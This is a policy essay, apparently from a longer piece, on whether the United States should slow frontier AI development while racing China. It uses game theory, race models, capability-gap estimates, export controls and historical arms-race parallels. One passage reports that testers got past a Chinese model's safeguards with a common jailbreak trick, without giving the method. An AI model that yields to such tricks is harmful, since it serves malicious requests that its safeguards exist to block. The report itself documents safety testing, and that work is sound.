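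AI may also require more complete restraint than earlier technologies did. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that stops most plants from being built prevents most of the danger. Korzekwa notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a rule as effective as nuclear regulation would not be enough.

Asilomar is the closest precedent for a short, agreed delay to valuable research. The biologists agreed to postpone some experiments and kept to that agreement for seven months, longer than any delay Amodei proposes. But they agreed two years before Genentech was founded, when few of them had money at stake in the experiments.

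## The argument that rivalry rules out slowing down alone

Governments fear that a foreign power would dominate them if they slowed AI down, which the biologists who postponed their experiments in 1974 had no reason to fear. In early 2025 Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that one argument against American AI laws was "absolutely correct", namely that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. By September 2026 he wanted to slow frontier AI while still keeping the American lead.

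The two positions are compatible if the leading country has time to spare. In the interview, Amodei imagined the United States being two years ahead, spending six months of that lead on safety and still being in front. If the two countries were level, he said, each would have to fear that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other country would dominate it. The strength of the argument from rivalry therefore depends on how well four premises fit the circumstances.

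### The four premises

1. Frontier AI gives decisive power to the country that leads in it.
2. A rival will go on at full speed even if the leader slows down.
3. A leader that slows down will lose its lead.
4. A world in which the rival leads would be worse than the extra risk that comes from haste.

If all four premises are true, a leading country should not slow down alone. If any one is false, the conclusion no longer follows. A country can accept coming second in a technology that brings wealth but no lasting power over others. If the rival would slow down too, the leader stays ahead. A leader two years ahead can wait three months and still lead. And if rushing is dangerous enough, coming second may be better than rushing to win.

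Amodei's comparison of powerful AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" supports the first premise. He imagines about ten million people with the ability of Nobel laureates, who could speed up science, analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones. That would be an enormous advantage, but it would be decisive only if the leader could use it before the rival had a similar system.

Officials may accept the fourth premise without comparing the two dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind unacceptable. Someone who treats falling behind as infinitely bad will think no danger justifies a delay.

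The premises also affect one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. A government that speeds up because it expects its rival to race may therefore cause the rival to do so.

Even if all four premises are true, they count only against slowing down alone. They also give the leader a strong reason to want an agreement that slows its rival.

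### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each side whatever the other does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches this result by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. On that measure, a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But the measure leaves out accidents that would hurt both countries.

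If both sides fear such an accident enough, they may be in a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position. Each would rather share the stag than eat a rabbit, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. So a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will chase a rabbit before they do. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used the game to explain why states that want the same thing can fail to get it.

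The invented payoffs used earlier for two developers can also describe two countries. If racing ahead alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, because the winner has to live with a more dangerous AI, the game becomes a stag hunt.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2.5 |
| A goes fast | A gets 2.5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks B is to slow down. If that probability is p, going slow is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) on average and going fast is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Going slow is better when p is above two-thirds.

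The two games call for different policies. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires a penalty for cheating, or repeated rounds in which each side can punish the other for it. In a stag hunt, reassurance that the other side will cooperate can be enough. Jervis recommends inspection. He also recommends dividing one large bargain into small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Two countries could begin by each delaying one training run for a month.

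A country can also limit the harm it would suffer if a rival cheated. If going slow against a fast rival were worth 1.5 to A instead of 1, A would need to be only 50% sure that B would go slow too. Better defences against cyberattack might have this effect. Jervis gives the example of the hydrogen bomb debate, in which the two sides disagreed about how much harm the United States would suffer by coming second. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

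Jervis also describes a third possibility, the game of chicken. Two countries are playing it if the worst outcome for each is that both race, worse even than being left behind. The best response to a rival that won't slow down is then to slow down alone, which gives each country a reason to convince the other that it will keep racing no matter what.

Real governments keep making decisions rather than choosing once and waiting for the result. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argued that both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. The two models are still useful for identifying someone's assumptions. A person who says that no assurance from China could justify a slowdown is describing a prisoner's dilemma, and should be able to explain why winning a dangerous race is better than not having one.

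### The security dilemma

States often alarm others when they try to protect themselves, a problem Jervis calls the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but any navy that could do this could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Similarly, an AI model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own systems or break into someone else's.

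The security dilemma weakens the second premise, because a rival may be racing out of fear and might slow down if it felt safer. Jervis argues that the dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI, since a foreign government can't tell from outside what a data centre is for. Countries could still favour measures that protect them without threatening anyone, such as repairing the software that runs their power grids.

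People caught in a security dilemma can easily overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 about whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned that neither might build. An official who asks only what happens if America slows down and China does not also overlooks the option of both slowing down.

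The opposite mistake can be worse. Reassurance works on a frightened rival but fails against one that wants to dominate. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances they could satisfy, and Jervis says the resulting policy "helped destroy Europe".

### How a race wears down safety

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

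A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

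s = µ/(e × n)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. Safety increases with µ, because cutting corners helps less when skill matters more.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, when µ is 1. At that value, dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible difference in skill.

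| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The most surprising result is that the race is safest when the teams don't know who is ahead. When everyone knows, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity would double its safety level to 0.6.

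The general pattern has exceptions. At low enmity, letting every team know all the teams' capabilities can be safer than letting each know only its own, as the 42% and 56% in the table show. Adding teams can even reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. Their model supports the worry behind the argument from rivalry, since careful teams lose races to careless ones. But it also suggests that a government that increases hostility to win makes a disaster more likely. Because each team chooses its safety level only once, the model can't show whether a rival would respond to a visible slowdown by slowing down too.

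### Models in which rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and react to each other. The level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises steadily, but more slowly than a company can advance at full speed. If the leading company goes beyond that level, both companies run a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

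If that risk is low, the companies always race. If it is intermediate, racing and pacing are both stable, much as in a stag hunt. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

In one example from the intermediate range, two companies that start level would each get 0.400 by pacing together, about 16% more than the 0.345 they would get by racing. A company with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down while its rival races, against 0.345 if it races too. In such a case, a leader that tried a slowdown would lose less than 2% if its rival failed to follow.

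Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that can hide its newest models for long enough can build a large lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but they modelled a different use of it. Their teams learn who is ahead and then choose how much risk to take, whereas the companies in the newer model learn whether a rival has cheated and can punish it by racing. Inspectors might therefore do most good by confirming that a country has kept to a limit without revealing how good its models are.

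The companies in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or pause to make their AI completely safe. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. In the harshest version, winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both.

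With moderate uncertainty about who will win, their formulas imply that two evenly matched states will each pause if the other does once C is above about 0.8, and will pause even if the other races once C is above about 2.2. If one state is far enough ahead to win 73% of the time when both make the same choice, it will pause alone once C is above 0.7, because it still has a good chance of winning. The state behind will keep racing until C reaches about 1.6. Between those two values, the leader pauses out of self-interest, even though it knows its rival will not.

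Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model also favors pausing by assuming that a pause removes all the risk from the state that pauses. It still disproves the claim that slowing down alone can never be in a country's interest.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. In its equations, the cost of a catastrophe cancels out because both countries would suffer it, which leaves only the fear of being second. Cancelling the cost is reasonable if the rival would soon build equally dangerous AI whatever the leader did. But if the leader can make a catastrophe less likely by slowing down, the cost doesn't cancel, and the decision depends on how large that reduction in risk is.

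### One decision in numbers

A leading country can compare its two choices with a single formula. Give its own safe success a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0. A rival's safe success is worth v, which is the same as 1 − e in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Let f be the leader's risk of catastrophe if it goes fast and s its risk if it goes slow. If it slows down, the rival overtakes it with probability q and then has its own risk of catastrophe, r. Slowing alone is better if

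(1 − q)(1 − s) + q(1 − r)v > 1 − f

The first term on the left covers the case where the leader stays ahead, and the second covers the case where the rival overtakes it. The right-hand side assumes that a leader who goes fast is sure to stay ahead.

Suppose going fast carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and going slow a 5% risk. The rival's risk is 20%, and it has a 30% chance of overtaking a slow leader. If a safe victory for the rival is worth half as much as the leader's own, slowing is worth 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.785. Going fast is worth 0.8, so the leader should go fast. If the rival's safe victory is instead worth 0.6 times the leader's own, slowing is worth 0.809 and the leader should slow down. Small changes to the other assumptions can also reverse the answer.

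| Assumptions | Value of slowing | Value of going fast | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.5 | 0.785 | 0.800 | Fast |
| v = 0.6 | 0.809 | 0.800 | Slow |
| v = 0.5, but the chance of being overtaken is 20% | 0.840 | 0.800 | Slow |
| v = 0.6, but the rival's risk is 30% | 0.791 | 0.800 | Fast |
| v = 0.6, but slowing cuts the leader's risk only to 10% | 0.774 | 0.800 | Fast |
| v = 0.5, but even a fast leader has a 10% chance of being overtaken | 0.785 | 0.760 | Slow |

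The last row matters because a leader can be overtaken even if it doesn't slow down. Only the *extra* chance of being overtaken counts against slowing down. People often overlook this and assume that the leader would otherwise be certain to win.

The numbers matter less at the extremes. If the rival can't catch up, q is 0 and slowing is better whenever it reduces the risk at all. The argument from rivalry is right when the rival is certain to overtake and is as reckless as a fast leader. Slowing then gives away the lead without making anyone safer, so it is better only if the leader would prefer the rival to win.

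Much of the disagreement is about v. Someone who expects a rival's victory to bring permanent dictatorship may set it near zero, or below zero if dictatorship seems worse than catastrophe. A Brazilian who doesn't mind which country wins would set it at 1, which makes slowing worth 0.905 with the original risks. The leading country's government decides whether to slow down, but people everywhere bear the risk of catastrophe. Racing can therefore be rational for the leading country even when the risks outweigh the benefits for the rest of the world.

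### What the extra time is worth

In the formula, the leader automatically lowers the risk by slowing down. In practice, safety researchers have to use the time well. Amodei thinks they could not have done so in 2023 but could now. He compares studying AI's dangers on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

He is probably right about technical research, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to write laws and train evaluators. The United States still has no federal law of this kind. However, an early pause that seemed pointless might have made people less willing to accept a later one. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among many ways a pause could backfire. Another is that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when it ends.

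Bostrom agrees that extra time is more useful late in development than early. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test that system directly. He therefore advises developing it quickly and deploying it slowly, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei wants to slow down sooner, partly because he thinks the destructive swarm of agents he fears could be only 6 to 12 months away. A country that followed Bostrom's advice would also need to be sure it could stop at the right moment, which is hard if AI is improving itself.

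Waiting has a downside even without a rival. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 10 million in a 60-day wait. Those deaths count against waiting only if superintelligence would have prevented them, and new treatments take time to test and distribute. But if AI will eventually cure most diseases, many people would die because of a long delay.

To find the best length of delay, Bostrom assumes that successful superintelligence would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting about eight months. The average person has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in a year, and the launch would have had an 80% chance of going well, so a year's wait lowers that person's chance of getting the longer life by about two percentage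 points. A short wait is still worthwhile because research at first lowers the risk of catastrophe slightly faster than that. If research halved the risk every year, the best wait would be 2.6 years. If the risk started at 1%, it would be best to launch immediately at either rate of research progress.

These results depend on counting only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges that if future generations count too, extinction matters far more and even very long delays can be worthwhile. His assumption about lifespans also strongly favours speed. A person who gained only 20 years would accept a risk of at most 33% to have superintelligence immediately rather than never, compared with 97% for someone who gained more than a thousand years.

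Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs extinction against economic growth. In one version of his model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. If people's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their income, society should use the AI for 40 years. Incomes would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance that everyone dies in that time. At an annual risk of 2%, society should never start. If extra income loses value faster than the logarithm implies as people get richer, a common assumption in economics, society should stop after four and a half years even at a 1% risk.

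Jones made up those annual risks for illustration. His more useful finding is that, under the same assumption about income, society should accept a one-time extinction risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. If AI also halved death rates, the limit would rise to 29%, because people would be trading one risk of death for another. Promises of medical cures are therefore a much better argument for speed than promises of wealth. Jones adds that it may be best to delay while the risk can still fall. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden extended Jones's model to include pauses and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found that some were worthwhile.

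When the choice between slowing and going fast is close, the losses from waiting can reverse it. In the earlier example with v at 0.6, slowing was worth 0.809 and going fast 0.800. If each year of delay lowers the value of slowing by about 0.025, as Bostrom's figure for deaths suggests, a 60-day wait reduces it to 0.805, which is still better than going fast. A year's wait reduces it to 0.784, which is worse, so waiting that long would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe further.

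If the leader in AI slows down alone, cures may not be delayed much, because a rival may develop them. But the world doesn't gain much safety if that rival is reckless. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new system of enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Today's leads are short, so a competitor would catch up soon.

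## Whether the facts about the United States and China fit the argument

President Trump put the argument from rivalry briefly on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown. When a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also thought that winning would help with the risks. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. Researchers can measure whether the United States is ahead, but it is harder to say what a country would gain by staying ahead.

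### What a country would win

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) made a longer case for American leadership, four months before the company's chief executive called for a slowdown. Anthropic's main fear is repression, because dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do that work instead. Anthropic also expects that a government could field a new military capability within weeks of developing it. But the fear of automated repression applies to any government, and Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms partly because of domestic surveillance.

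Anthropic expects a long competition, not the contest with a winner that Trump describes. It warns that the word "race" suggests a finish line, and thinks a country could have the best models and still fall behind if it is slow to use them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), finding little evidence that China's government was racing towards superintelligence.

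Anthropic's Mythos model gives some idea of what a lead of several months is worth. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners an early version, which helped Firefox's developers fix more security flaws in one month than in the whole of 2025. By November, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It derived the attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. The head start gave defenders time to fix their software, but it gave the United States no lasting power over China. A lead in much more capable AI could be worth far more.

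### How far behind China is

CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in April. It treats models like students sitting an exam, where the result depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model succeeds is

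p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to all the results, then puts ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task where the Chinese model succeeds half the time, the American one would succeed about 93% of the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model at DeepSeek's level and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before.

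Other estimates in months are similar. Epoch AI, whose index also combines many tests, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives a similar lag for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's own hacking index. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

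Estimates in percentages make the gap sound much smaller. Stanford's AI Index described it as "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%.

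### Why the estimates differ

The percentage gap between two models' scores depends heavily on how hard the test is. If both models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores cannot be far apart. CAISI's results show this within a single comparison.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
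| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, its model was about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private so that developers could not train on the answers. That makes its estimate more convincing than DeepSeek's, but CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to be ahead. The Decoder points out that independent measurements showed a steady gap, while CAISI found that it was widening.

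A Chinese model can also be nearly level with American models in one skill and far behind in another. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing the visible parts of websites, which prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking, which matters more than web design in a contest over national power. A week after the release, British and American government testers published their results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). When they asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome, Kimi K3 never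 gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

Release dates can also mislead, because companies use models before they sell them. One forum commenter, in *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, noted that a Chinese model had matched an American one within two months of its release. But Anthropic already had Mythos in February, so the commenter put the true gap at about six months. Chinese companies may be holding back models too.

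Most of this evidence fits a lead of four to nine months, much shorter than the two years in Amodei's example. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would cause a delay of about four months. If China's pace stayed the same, that would reduce a seven-month lead to three months and eliminate a four-month lead. The premise that slowing down means losing the lead is therefore false for a delay of a few weeks, doubtful for a 60-day wait and probably true for a year-long pause.

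### A larger lead in computing power

Bogaart and her colleagues at Epoch AI found that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. 何映辰 (2026) reported in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

China has stayed close to the United States with much less compute. According to the AI Futures Project, this is because progress depends on the compute that a single project can use, and American chips are divided among many companies. It estimated that Google, probably the richest in compute, had about 15% of the world's total and OpenAI had 5% to 10%, while DeepSeek had barely 1%. If China put its whole share into one project, that project could roughly match OpenAI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench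 is harder to beat than any single lab*, instead sees strength in China's dozens of strong laboratories, because the country can withstand the failure of several. But China cannot have both advantages at once, because each additional laboratory needs chips that a single large project would use.

Planned spending supports the same conclusion. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in a single year.

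The American lead in compute makes a slowdown less risky than the gap between models suggests. American companies would keep their chips during a waiting period, so if a Chinese company caught up, they would still have several times as much compute and could probably regain the lead. The danger would be that a rival could gain a lasting advantage from only a few months in front.

### What China's government wants

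The argument also assumes that China would keep going at full speed. Its official goals don't suggest a wish to stop. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets a target of having AI agents and smart devices in use across 90% of key fields by the same year. Both plans focus more on using AI throughout the economy than on building superintelligence. Some companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal in September 2025.

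Since 2023 Chinese law has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The state can therefore delay a product in a way that Washington mostly can't. But much of the rules' purpose is censorship, and they exempt research and internal use, where a slowdown would have to take effect. Beijing has also been willing to hurt its own technology companies. In 2020 it stopped Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin.

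President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and that it had to be "safe, reliable and controllable", according to the state news agency Xinhua. He called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. "Controllable" can mean that AI stays under human control, but it can also mean that AI doesn't weaken the Communist Party's control of the population. Either meaning would give him a reason to fear an AI system that nobody could control.

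Companies have not always turned such concerns into safety work. According to Anthropic's paper *2028*, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI found that an earlier DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is a reason not to slow down if such a rival is likely to take the lead.

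In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models abroad but would still let foreigners use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft resembles American export controls more than Amodei's proposals, because it would limit who gets Chinese AI without limiting how fast Chinese companies build it.

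Chinese state media called the September slowdown plan an American strategy of containment (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Trump rejected the same plan for the opposite reason, saying it would help China. The Chinese suspicion has some basis. In May, Anthropic had urged the United States to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Amodei still wanted to keep an American lead when he asked for a slowdown. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan would leave China permanently second.

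None of this shows what China would do if the United States slowed down first, because the United States has not tried it. But the two governments discussed AI in 2026, which at least suggests that the Chinese government thinks it has something to gain from talking.

### Would a slower leader slow its followers?

People who argue from rivalry usually assume that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. But if Chinese companies make progress partly by copying American ones, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. One way to copy is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies also learn from published research, and sometimes just from seeing that something is possible.

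On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and quotes an article in Chinese state-owned media that called distillation a "back door" on which the laboratories depend. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). That defence has some merit, since American companies also distil models, though usually their own. One American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

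The Decoder thinks Kimi K3's uneven results support the accusation. American companies try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about websites. But the results would look similar if Moonshot had simply worked harder on websites.

A simple model shows how much copying could matter. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and slows to three-quarters of its old speed for a year. The follower makes progress at its own speed g, where 1 is the leader's old speed, and also closes a fixed share k of the gap each month by copying:

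follower's progress per month = g + k × gap

Before the slowdown, the gap was steady, so k = (1 − g)/7. The leader makes nine months of progress in the year. The table gives the follower's progress on the same scale.

| Follower's speed without copying | Its progress in the year | Leader's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (it copies nothing) | 12 months | 4.0 months |
| 0.5 | 11 months | 5.0 months |
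| 0 (it only copies) | 10.4 months | 5.6 months |

The follower slows down only a little in the first year, because it can still copy the work that gave the leader its lead. If the slowdown continued, a follower with a speed of 0.5 would eventually slow to the leader's new pace and stay three and a half months behind. Because the follower relies partly on copying, the leader gives up less by slowing down, but it still gives up something. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows which row is closest to the truth.

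How much of its lead the leader keeps also depends on what it delays. Followers can distil only the models they can access, so releasing models later preserves more of the lead. The waiting period in California's SB 27 would shrink the lead, because a Chinese company using false accounts could distil a new model and use it for research while its developer had to wait. A government that imposed such a wait would need to restrict foreign use of the model for the same period.

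### Can export controls buy time?

Export controls are a more direct way to protect a lead. American law limits sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In the earlier numerical example, a modest cut in the chance of being overtaken made slowing the better choice, and chip controls might achieve a similar cut. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations.

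China would find it hard to replace the missing chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Selling American chips to China could make up much of the shortfall. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

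The controls also have gaps. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic adds that Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, which the law doesn't prevent because it covers the sale of chips but not remote use. Anthropic thinks the United States could extend its lead to 12 to 24 months by closing such gaps and stopping distillation. The company would profit from weaker competitors, but the evidence on compute gives its view some support.

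Critics object that the controls feed the rivalry they are meant to manage. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says openly that the controls' real target is advanced AI, which is what Beijing means by containment. A government under such pressure has more reason to build its own chips and less reason to trust an offer of mutual restraint. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls began, and that the controls have not brought China close to self-sufficiency. That answers the worry about chips better than the one about trust. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, more hostility between the teams reduces safety, regardless of how fast each team is.

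Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the United States uses the time it gains. If it develops AI just as fast, it will have angered China without gaining any safety. Trump has said he wants to keep the lead, and has shown little interest in using it to slow down.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Governments have misjudged their rivals in earlier races. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous December and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. But by 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war, and the work shrank to modest reactor research. The Allies did not know this, and the United States spent about $2 billion on its own bomb.

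The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German atomic bomb, but it continued after that reason was gone. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost nobody else did. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and three months later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

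The second mistake began in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. American intelligence soon estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States was well ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1962 Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for having fewer long-range missiles than the United States.

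In both cases Americans mistook what a rival could do for what it was doing. Anyone can test a Chinese model within days of its release, so a mistake as large as the missile gap is unlikely for released models. Americans could more easily be wrong about unreleased models, or about whether Xi wants superintelligence.

Governments underestimate rivals too. On 20 September 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. Forecasts about Chinese AI have been wrong in both directions. In the spring of 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year, but in December the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was still several points behind. A year later, American officials took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months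 behind, until the release of Kimi K3 suggested that the gap was smaller.

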